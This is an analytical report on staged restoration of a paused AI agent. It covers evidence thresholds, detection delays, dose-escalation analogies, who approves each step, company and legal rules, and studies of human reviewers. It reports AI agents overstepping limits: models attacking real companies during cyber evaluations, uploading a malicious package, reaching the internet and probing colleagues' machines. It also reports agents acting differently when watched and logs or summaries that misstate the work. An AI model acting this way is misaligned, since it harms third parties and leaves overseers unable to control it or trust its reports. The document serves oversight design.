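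*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that correctly processing a permitted item can make an agent more likely to process a similar but forbidden one later. The paper tested 13 freely available models on queues of ten routine items, such as refunds to issue or files to delete. The seventh item was forbidden, for example because the refund was too large to issue without a manager's approval. In some queues, the third item looked similar but was allowed. A short session may end before the agent has seen both kinds of item, so a record built from short sessions is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in long ones.

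New permissions also make the old record less informative, so the operator should count only the tasks in which the agent could have committed the violation in question. If only 12 of the agent's 300 clean tasks exposed it to a stray credential, the upper limit on the probability that it will misuse the next one is 22 per cent.

Research on self-driving vehicles gives some idea of how much old evidence is worth. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that count driving from before a change if there is reason to think the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with 200 clean scenarios in a vehicle's new setting. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raised confidence in the vehicle's safety from 84.4 per cent to only about 89.9, and further old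 evidence would have added very little. The new setting was also gentler, with adverse conditions in 9 per cent of scenarios, down from 14. A restored agent moves in the opposite direction, into settings where it can do more harm, so its old record should count for less than the vehicle's did.

The agent may also behave differently when it thinks somebody is watching. Even if it doesn't, a supervised record has a flaw that Taneja and Weber point out in their own method. They count approvals from a process in which a person can reject bad actions, so the count measures how the agent and the reviewer perform together, but the operator needs to know how the agent performs alone. Treating each rejected action as a violation helps, and their system restarts the count after every rejection, but this doesn't show what the agent will do once nobody can reject its actions.

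The agent's instructions may also change when it works alone. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which a rule conflicts with finishing the task, notes that agents commonly have orders to continue until the task is done. It argues that violation rates measured without such orders may understate the rates for autonomous agents. The operator should therefore give the agent the same instructions during the hold period that it will have afterwards.

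Repeated checks can weaken the stated confidence if the agent is allowed to try again after failing. An agent that oversteps in 1 per cent of its actions has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 actions without overstepping. Over ten separate attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 40 per cent. Checking one unbroken clean record many times does not weaken the confidence, because an agent can pass a late check only if it has passed all the earlier ones.

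Taneja and Weber's scheme requires an agent to get 149 clean approvals in a row before it can act alone in a class of work where the operator tolerates a 2 per cent failure rate. There is no limit on attempts. They calculate that this would take 965 approvals on average, and present that figure as the amount of review the method requires. But the figure assumes an agent that fails exactly 2 per cent of the time, and one that fails 0.1 per cent of the time would need only about 160 approvals. The larger number mostly shows that a poor agent will eventually qualify if nobody limits its attempts.

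An operator can avoid this by keeping the whole record after a violation. With one violation among $n$ actions, the upper limit is about $4.7/n$, so the agent needs a record more than 1.5 times as long as one with no violations to earn the same step. If engineers have repaired the agent since the violation, a fresh count is fairer, but the reviewer should still know how many counts came before it. Weber and Taneja judge promotions on blocks of work that don't overlap, which also makes it harder to pick out a lucky stretch.

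Errors from separate counts add up in a similar way. If an operator starts a new count at each of six steps, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can reach 26 per cent. Replacing $3/n$ with $4.8/n$ lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. The problem is bigger for large companies. Taneja and Weber note that an operator making 100 such decisions should expect to promote about five agents wrongly, although this assumes that all 100 are just bad enough to deserve refusal. For software that generates many candidate routines at once, *Making Agents More Consistent* likewise recommends controlling the error rate across the whole batch.

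Finally, some violations go unnoticed. If the operator detects a share $d$ of them, a record with no detected violations gives an upper limit of $3/(dn)$. Detecting only half therefore doubles the original limit to $6/n$. The operator can estimate $d$ by staging violations. If staff catch all 20 staged violations, the same method gives a detection rate of at least 86 per cent for violations like those staged.

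The effects of these problems multiply. If the 300 clean actions amount to 100 independent tasks, and monitoring catches half of all violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is 6 per cent. The step of 3,000 actions could then bring 180 violations instead of 30.

### Waiting for faults to surface

An operator who noticed every violation immediately, and paused the agent each time, would see one violation instead of 30 or 180. Long steps are dangerous mainly because nobody notices the early violations until much later. A hold period therefore has to last longer than it takes to find a fault.

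That can take months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of its models' attacks on real companies to April. The company began to search the records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, because OpenAI had disclosed its own break-in on 21 July. It found the attacks on 24 July, about three months after the earliest one.

Nobody else reported a problem to Anthropic in the meantime. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security system removed the malicious package about an hour after one model uploaded it, but the removal did not alert Anthropic. An operator can't treat the absence of complaints as a sign that the agent has behaved well.

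The 18-week ladder for the coding agent would fail if staff took three months to find a violation. If the agent committed a violation in its first week and staff found it 13 weeks later, the agent would already have worked unsupervised on live systems for three weeks, possibly as five copies.

A simple precaution is to count an action as clean only when it is old enough that staff would probably have found a violation by then. If the agent completes 50 tasks a week and needs 300 clean ones, the tasks alone take six weeks. If reviewers usually finish reading the logs within two weeks, the hold period should be eight weeks. With a three-month delay, it would be 19 weeks, and reading the logs sooner would be better than waiting that long. Staged violations can show how fast staff respond, though an unforeseen real fault will probably take longer to find.

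The delay also limits how fast the agent should work. An agent that takes 50 actions a day and oversteps in 1 per cent of them will commit five or six violations in 11 days and about 45 in three months. OpenAI's agents had internet access for 11 days in July before an alert exposed them. Cutting the agent to ten actions a day would reduce both numbers to a fifth, but would also slow the collection of evidence.

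Extra copies make the problem worse. A hundred copies can complete 300 actions in minutes, long before anyone could find a fault in one of them, so the ladder sets a minimum time as well as a minimum number of tasks. Bishop and colleagues show the same effect in a growing fleet of vehicles. In their example, five vehicles run for two years, and then the developer starts building ten a month. The period for which the developer can be 95 per cent confident of no accidents falls to ten months, because the larger fleet uses up the permitted driving sooner. If the developer instead builds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period falls only to 15.4 months.

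### Dose escalation in drug trials

Doctors testing a new cancer drug in people for the first time also have to raise exposure in steps without knowing what level is dangerous. In a phase I trial, they look for the highest dose with acceptable side effects. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, this is usually the dose at which about 20 to 33 per cent of patients have a side effect severe enough to rule out a higher dose.

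The most common method is the 3+3 rule. Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher one. If one has a severe side effect, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients have severe side effects at the same dose, the trial stops and the dose below becomes the recommended maximum. The rule is simple but imprecise. A dose that causes severe side effects in 30 per cent of patients will pass about half the time.

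Model-based designs, such as the continual reassessment method, start from an estimated curve that relates dose to side effects. Statisticians update the curve after each patient or group, and the next patients receive the dose that now looks closest to the target. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021) report in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* that this method finds the correct maximum dose more often than the 3+3 rule. Their earlier paper, *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (2016), reanalysed a real trial. Both methods found the right dose, but the 3+3 rule put six patients on doses that were too low and six on toxic ones, and every version of the model-based method reduced those numbers.

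The results from completed trials are less clear. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) compared 84 trials of targeted cancer drugs. Trials using the 3+3 rule gave an average of nine patients a dose above the maximum, compared with four in trials using a model-based design and ten in trials using an accelerated design, which raises the dose faster at the start. All three types gave about 20 patients doses below the maximum, even though the maximum averaged 30 times the starting dose in the model-based trials and nine times in the 3+3 trials.

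Only six of the trials were model-based, and doctors may have chosen bolder designs for drugs they expected to be safer. The review also can't show which method is faster, because only 20 of the trials reported how long they took and none of those was model-based. Among those 20, the median was 26 months for the 3+3 rule and 28 months for accelerated designs.

The model-based method's advantage may disappear when there are few steps. Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with only three doses. The 3+3 rule found the right dose in 45.7 per cent of trials on average, while the model-based method found it in 36.1 to 49.3 per cent, depending largely on how good the initial estimate was. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suggest that trials may still use rules like 3+3 because they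 are easy to explain. It is reasonable to choose a simple rule for restoring an agent on the same grounds, because colleagues can check whether the reviewer followed it.

Like these trials, the coding agent's ladder starts small and sets its stopping conditions in advance. Operators can also learn from the trials' problems with late side effects. In a few of the trials that Le Tourneau and colleagues reviewed, doctors later lowered the maximum dose because severe side effects had appeared after the observation period.

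In a cancer drug trial, a severe side effect in a quarter of patients can be acceptable when a weaker dose might not help, but no company would accept an agent that misused a quarter of the credentials it found. One patient's reaction is also little help in predicting the next patient's, whereas copies of an agent share the same fault, so 100 copies are not 100 independent subjects. An agent, unlike a drug, may also recognise that it is in a trial.

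Another difficulty with using the model-based method for agents is that it needs a single scale on which risk rises with dose. The number of actions could serve as one, but it isn't obvious whether network access is a higher dose than a four-hour session. Operators also have very few published restorations from which to estimate a curve. For a restoration with about six steps, a simple rule fixed in advance is probably better for now. Operators do have one advantage over doctors in that they can replay the same dangerous situation hundreds of times in a sandbox before exposing anyone to the next step.

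## Who should decide whether an agent moves up a step?

A named person who did not repair the agent and does not need it back should approve each step. Such a person can be hard to find because the people who know the agent best are usually those who work with it every day.

### Four roles

Restoring an agent requires someone to request more permissions, someone to produce the evidence, someone to approve or refuse the request, and someone who can halt the agent if the approval was a mistake. At the software company, the two teams with unfinished work request the permissions. The engineers who repaired the agent produce most of the evidence, and another team writes tests that those engineers never see. A manager outside all of these teams decides whether to approve the request. The monitoring software can halt the agent, as can many people, including the on-call engineers and the owners of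 the customer database.

Even an honest reviewer can be biased by another role in the process. If the person who asks for the agent to move up also approves the move, the forty waiting tasks will influence every decision, because the delay is visible each morning while the next violation is only a possibility. An engineer who both repairs the agent and approves its return will naturally look for signs that three weeks of work succeeded, and also chooses which results to look at.

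Asking for a step up is harder to separate from producing the evidence for it, since the team that runs the agent knows where the logs are. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff would have to wait until their training runs met the company's new requirements, however long that took. A rule like this makes the people waiting eager to do the safety work but also to declare it finished, so somebody else has to check that it is finished.

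The approver should be able to halt the agent but shouldn't be the only one who can, because halting it means admitting that the approval was wrong. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts shares the job among its safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The research team will often want the work to continue. But if it is sure an alarm is false and the security team isn't, nobody has conclusively shown that, and the activity should stop.

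A small company may not have four suitable people. It should then at least have different people request and approve each step, even if that means borrowing a reviewer from another department.

### When the user decides

When the monitor on OpenAI's long-horizon model pauses a session, for example, the user who started the work decides whether it continues. OpenAI describes no second check on that decision.

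The user knows things that nobody else does. If the monitor stops a coding session because the agent logged in to an unfamiliar server, the user may know at once that the task required it. Sending every such pause to a safety team would take hours and probably teach staff to avoid long sessions. The session also resumes with only the permissions it had before. OpenAI itself decided whether staff could use the model at all.

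The user who makes the request also judges the evidence and approves the request, within a few minutes and while waiting for a result. The user may also lack the right to approve what the agent did. In one of OpenAI's replays, the model tried to get into other employees' machines. The person running that session could excuse a strange command on their own machine, but had no right to excuse an attempt to get into a colleague's.

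A reasonable limit would let users dismiss alarms that concern only their own files and machines, and send the rest to someone else. The operator should also review dismissed alarms in bulk. A user who has dismissed nine alarms in a week may have a badly tuned monitor, or an agent that is repeatedly testing its limits.

### Comparing the candidates

The ratings below are rough, and a particular person may be much better or worse than the row suggests.

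| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's user | Knows the purpose of the task, but sees only a few sessions | Low, because the user wants the result | Minutes | Weak, since the harm may fall on others |
| The team that runs the agent | Best knowledge of the logs, the setup and the repair | Low, because its own work depends on the agent | Hours | To managers who may also want the agent back |
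| An internal safety group | Good knowledge of models and of past incidents | Moderate, with the same employer as everyone else | Days | Unclear if the group only advises |
| Company leadership or the board | Mostly summaries written by others | Low for leadership, higher for outside directors | Days or weeks | The clearest inside the company |
| An outside evaluator | Strong technical skill, but sees what the company shows | Fairly high, though future access depends on the company | Weeks | Mainly to its own reputation |
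| A regulator | Depends heavily on the company's reports | High | Weeks or months | To courts and elected officials |

Candidates further down the table are more independent but less knowledgeable, so no single candidate is right for every gate. The more harm a step could do, the further down the table its reviewer should be. For the coding agent, an engineering manager from another team could approve the first three steps, in which nothing takes effect until a person accepts it. The head of security should approve the return to live systems. Asking the board to decide whether an agent may read copied code would waste its time, and it would soon approve such requests without reading them.

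The number of decisions also affects who can make them. Restoring one agent takes six decisions over 18 weeks, so a company restoring 100 agents would need 600. People lower in the organisation will have to make most of them, under rules that a senior person has approved.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic assign the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the Safety Advisory Group much the same three choices as the reviewer at a gate. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision. That person can decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by stalling. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand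 reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision.

OpenAI wrote these rules mainly for deploying models, and they don't fit a restart well. If there is evidence that safeguards aren't working, OpenAI commits to checking it and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to stopping in the meantime. The rule for models at the Critical level is stricter and does fix a restart condition in advance. OpenAI must halt their development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

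OpenAI's critics doubt that it met this condition. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the company restarted its largest training run and gave Astra the Critical label without adding any such safeguards to the framework, and calls the safeguards for Astra improvised. OpenAI could answer that its August posts specified safeguards, but it had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became that dangerous.

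Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a new version of the rules was coming. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include one, so the April 2025 version still seems to be current. On 18 November OpenAI added that models need a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, that the Safety Advisory Group may review them, and that the board committee provides oversight. A model returning after a fault would presumably need the same review, but a rule for restarts should require the Group's review, not just allow it.

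The committee has stronger powers under a separate agreement. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation kept control of a new for-profit company. The California Attorney General (2025) secured a contract giving the foundation's safety committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware's terms include the same power (Delaware News, 2025). Directors of the for-profit company must also set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security. If restarting an agent counts as such a question, they cannot approve it to avoid losing profit. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of these questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a restart counts.

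Anthropic's arrangements centre on its Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risk from its models and explains why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. The latest published version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Since version 3.2, in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the Trust can appoint directors. According to Anthropic, it also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings.

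The Trust can do more in one situation, when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already create. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must then both approve. Requiring both approvals is sensible here because "everyone else's agent can do this too" is an easy argument to make under pressure. But these powers apply to reports on whole models, and an operator deciding whether one agent gets its network access back needs a quicker, more specific process.

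### Does advice without a veto protect anyone?

Critics object that OpenAI's structure gives its safety group no real veto. If leadership can approve or reject whatever the group recommends, the group can block a restart only when leadership agrees. Leadership is also most likely to overrule the group when the pressure to restart is greatest, which is when a company needs the group most. The usual example is the Challenger disaster of January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them and seven people died.

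The case against vetoes is that somebody has to be accountable for the whole decision. A safety group is held responsible for the harm an agent does but not for the work it leaves undone, so with a veto it could refuse everything with few consequences for itself. If several groups hold vetoes, each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. OpenAI's framework at least makes clear that the chief executive or a named delegate accepts the remaining risk.

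Giving each reviewer a veto also means that more safe steps are refused. Suppose each reviewer wrongly passes an unsafe step 20 per cent of the time and wrongly refuses a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If three reviewers work independently and all must agree, an unsafe step gets through only 0.8 per cent of the time. But they refuse 27 per cent of safe steps, and a safe agent has a 15 per cent chance of passing six gates without a refusal, compared with 53 per cent under a single reviewer. Reviewers who all read the same summary will tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces both the extra protection and the extra refusals.

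The safety committee's approval right partly answers the objection, since OpenAI's leadership can't simply overrule it. The committee has also used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions had delayed others. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but notes that the committee is made up of part-time board members and shows no public sign of having dedicated staff. It adds that nobody outside knows whether the committee had any part in the decisions before the Hugging Face break-in.

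At the time of that assessment, Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the American government's centre for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His appointment adds expertise and some independence, but a committee still needs people to read the logs for it.

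Timing is a bigger weakness than staffing. The power to reverse a decision is useful when a release takes weeks to prepare. But OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July and agents were on the internet by the next day, too soon for any committee that meets occasionally to have intervened.

A better rule would keep a single accountable decision-maker but make overruling a refusal slow and conspicuous. If the safety group refuses a step, the chief executive could still approve it, but only after giving the board committee written reasons and then waiting, say, two working days before the step takes effect. If the group approves a step, the chief executive could overrule it and keep the agent restricted without delay. The software company could use the same rule, with the head of security able to refuse a step and the chief executive accountable for overruling a refusal.

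### Evaluators from outside

METR and Redwood Research tried a form of outside review inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, according to CNA, and the two could examine internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These precautions probably reflect AI companies' worry that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals.

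The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and in its restrictions on agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators expect future evaluations to be more open. METR had obtained better terms before. It could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) made the same statement about OpenAI, after three researchers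 had spent six days on the premises studying the Hugging Face attack. METR has also worked under tighter terms, needing approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before it could publish a June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

Limits on publication matter less to the approver, who could read all 61 pages, than to outsiders trying to judge the approver's decision. The unverified fixes matter to both, because an evaluator's discovery of a hole in the old environment doesn't show that the new one is safe unless the evaluator returns to test it. OpenAI restarted its large training run 17 days after the pilot ended, and no published account describes the evaluators having a say in the restart.

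For now, outside evaluators should therefore provide evidence but not decide whether an agent moves up a step. They can do this well if the company agrees beforehand to a second visit after the repairs, and if they can't lose access for writing a critical report. If they also approved the move, they would have to answer for its consequences, which a small nonprofit with one researcher on site could hardly do.

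### A regulator at the gate

In the case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, an outside authority controlled the return to service. On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. It told the company how to apply for reinstatement but set no end date for the suspension.

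The department let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the suspension was more like a demotion than a full isolation. Cruise went further and stopped driving on public roads nationwide. In April 2024 it resumed in Phoenix, Arizona, with people driving the cars to gather map data. The next month it let the cars drive themselves there with a safety driver ready to take over, and it later did the same in Texas. In September it announced a return to the San Francisco Bay Area, again beginning with human drivers. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California.

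Cruise chose most of these steps itself and took the early ones in other states, where California's regulator had no authority. The regulator controlled only the return to driverless operation in California, the step with the most potential for harm. This division of labour is sensible because a state agency can't easily judge every software update, but it can refuse to allow driverless operation until it is satisfied.

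The case also shows how much a regulator depends on the company's evidence. An independent approver is of little use if the company being judged controls the evidence and leaves out the worst part. The department accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report of the crash that omitted the dragging.

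Cruise's cars were vehicles under an existing public licensing system, not isolated agents in the strict sense. No comparable system licenses coding agents, so the hypothetical software company could restore its agent without outside permission.

### What the law requires before a restart

The law covers stopping and reporting more fully than restarting. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't specify who may switch the system back on, or on what evidence, and it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

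Other articles come closer to addressing restoration. A provider that finds its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. An operator under a similar duty would have to preserve the faulty agent before repairing it. But the provider generally decides when the correction is good enough, unless an authority steps in.

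The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict or recall the model from the European market, and impose fines. The Commission could use these powers to keep a model off the market until it was satisfied, much as California did with Cruise. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before restarting a model, and it is less clear how far the powers reach when the model is an internal research prototype that isn't for sale.

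California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to get approval before resuming. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking the law with an earlier release, told Fortune (2026) that the law amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Penalties for violations can run into millions of dollars.

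A company that put a rule for restarts into its plan would therefore be legally bound to follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan under both the Californian and the European rules, doesn't include one. Its section on incidents covers detection, investigation, longer-term fixes and reports to the authorities, but doesn't name anyone who decides when a stopped model may run again. For models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI commits to a new risk assessment and, where appropriate, an updated safety report if a serious incident undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, but it doesn't commit to finishing either before the model runs again.

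## How reliable is human review at the gate?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which admitted in August 2026 that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags on faulty training environments as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also expects to work more closely with the environments' builders to make its monitors more precise. Working with the builders needs some care, because they usually want their environments back in use.

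Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for the reviewers. They may have wrongly dismissed one valid flag in 100 or one in three, and those rates would call for very different remedies. Anthropic also doesn't explain why the reviewers made these mistakes. They may have been rushed, because the company was producing environments faster than it could check them that spring.

### Experiments with people who approve agents' actions

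Researchers have measured similar errors in people who approve an agent's actions one at a time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 American adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

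One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight required actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group began by writing standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule allowed an action, required the assistant to ask first, or forbade the action.

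The first group approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching actions and the second 46.1 per cent, even though the model had picked out all of them. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and did worst, approving 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions that came back to it. Yan can't say why, partly because this group saw only the actions that its own rules returned.

These figures depend on what counts as overreach. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, a step many users would welcome. If that call is excluded, the group's approval rate falls to 32 per cent. Nobody risked real money or data, and the session took about 11 minutes.

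A larger test had a much worse result. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced a routine permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The code wasn't the testers' own, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so a low refusal rate suited its argument.

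In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what the reviewer could see. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built it from raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe actions. More information helped the reviewers a great deal. Organising the same information around the action's consequence seemed to help further, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no further effect.

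| Experiment | What the reviewer saw | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine coding prompts | 86.4% |
| Yan | Every action | 40.3% |
| Yan | Actions that an AI model had escalated | 46.1% |
| Yan | Actions returned by the reviewer's own "ask" rules | 66.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The exact details of the action | 43.3% |
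| Hossain and colleagues | The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% |

People did worst in the experiment where bad actions were rarest. This may be because rare faults are easier to miss, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

### Why reviewers miss faults

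Most requests are harmless, so a reviewer who has just approved 50 of them has little reason to read the next one closely. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 per cent. These high rates don't prove carelessness, since nearly all of the requests may deserve approval.

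Automated warnings can have the same effect. The first stage of Anthropic's automated check wrongly flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, this stage would raise about nine valid flags and 849 false ones, so a person who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 99 per cent of the time. A second stage cuts the false flags to about 40 but misses 17 per cent of the dangerous actions, so only about one flag in six would be valid. If the monitors for training environments had a similar problem, it would help explain the wrong dismissals and why Anthropic wants the monitors to be more precise.

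Reviewers also defer to systems that usually work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older research on this, most of which concerns other kinds of automation. Reliable automation makes people complacent, so they monitor it less. They may also accept its recommendations without looking for information themselves, which researchers call automation bias. In a classic account of the "ironies of automation", Bainbridge pointed out that people whose routine work is automated must still step in when the machine fails, but get less of the practice they need to do it well.

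Dissanayake and colleagues then tested 36 people on programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A reviewer at a gate will mostly see records with no visible failure, because a team is unlikely to request a step while a test is failing.

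Anthropic's reviewers overruled the automation when they dismissed its flags, so deference to it doesn't explain those dismissals. A reviewer can trust an agent too much and its monitor too little, and at a gate both errors lead to approval.

Reviewers can miss an agent's error when they rely on its summary of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In one session, the agent's log recorded three items added to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. The researchers later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Those who accepted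 a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

A summary may also be deliberately misleading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who give reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wear them down with requests. At a restoration gate, the more likely problem is that the engineers who repaired the agent write an honest summary but leave out whatever they didn't think was important.

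Some work is too long or too technical to check. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the organised display and 7 of 30 with the plain log. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that an agent can produce more than people can realistically read, and may have narrow skills that its reviewers lack. The safety case assumed that human oversight of AI systems would work at least as well as oversight of employees, an assumption the review called "asserted, not demonstrated".

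Pressure from people waiting for the agent is the least studied of these causes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on 18 interviews and 115 survey responses, software practitioners reported that time pressure affects how closely they check an agent. But none of the three approval experiments included colleagues who needed the agent back.

### How far the experiments apply to a restoration gate

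A reviewer on the coding agent's ladder makes six decisions in 18 weeks, with time to prepare for each, so fatigue from constant prompts should matter much less. Anthropic's own data offer some support for this. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions, so people seem to engage more with larger decisions. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more faults, because a user may reject a sound plan just to do the job differently.

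Complacency probably carries over better. By the sixth gate, which decides whether the agent can work unsupervised on live systems, the reviewer has seen five clean records in a row. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking an AI system's work carefully at first, then handing tasks over once it seemed to be doing well.

Pressure on the reviewer is likely to be worse at a gate, because refusing a step up may hold back two teams for weeks, and both teams know who refused. Refusing a single command delays one task by only a few minutes, and the agent may find another way to do it. A prepared reviewer should still do far better than 13.6 per cent, but these experiments can't show how much better. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the whole field on similar grounds, because most research is either conceptual or based on artificial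 checking tasks.

### What might make reviewers better

In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending more decisions to a tiring reviewer improves safety at first and then reduces it. The researchers have not yet measured this fatigue in real people, so the result mainly shows that the idea is coherent. Giving the reviewer fewer, larger decisions might reduce fatigue, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command.

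The reviewer at a gate has to read some of the raw logs as well as the summary. A small random sample will usually miss a rare fault, so it is better to read the logs of every task in which the agent came across a credential or a refusal.

Hossain and colleagues tested software that blocks an action if it breaks the user's rules or if the record is too incomplete to tell whether it does. Under attack, one agent carried out harmful actions in 52 of 120 runs without the software and in 6 with it. The number of harmless tasks the agent finished fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the software had only partial records, however, the agent finished just 76.7 per cent of its harmless tasks. Refusing by default prevents few harmless tasks if the logs are complete, so the operator should fix the logging before the first gate.

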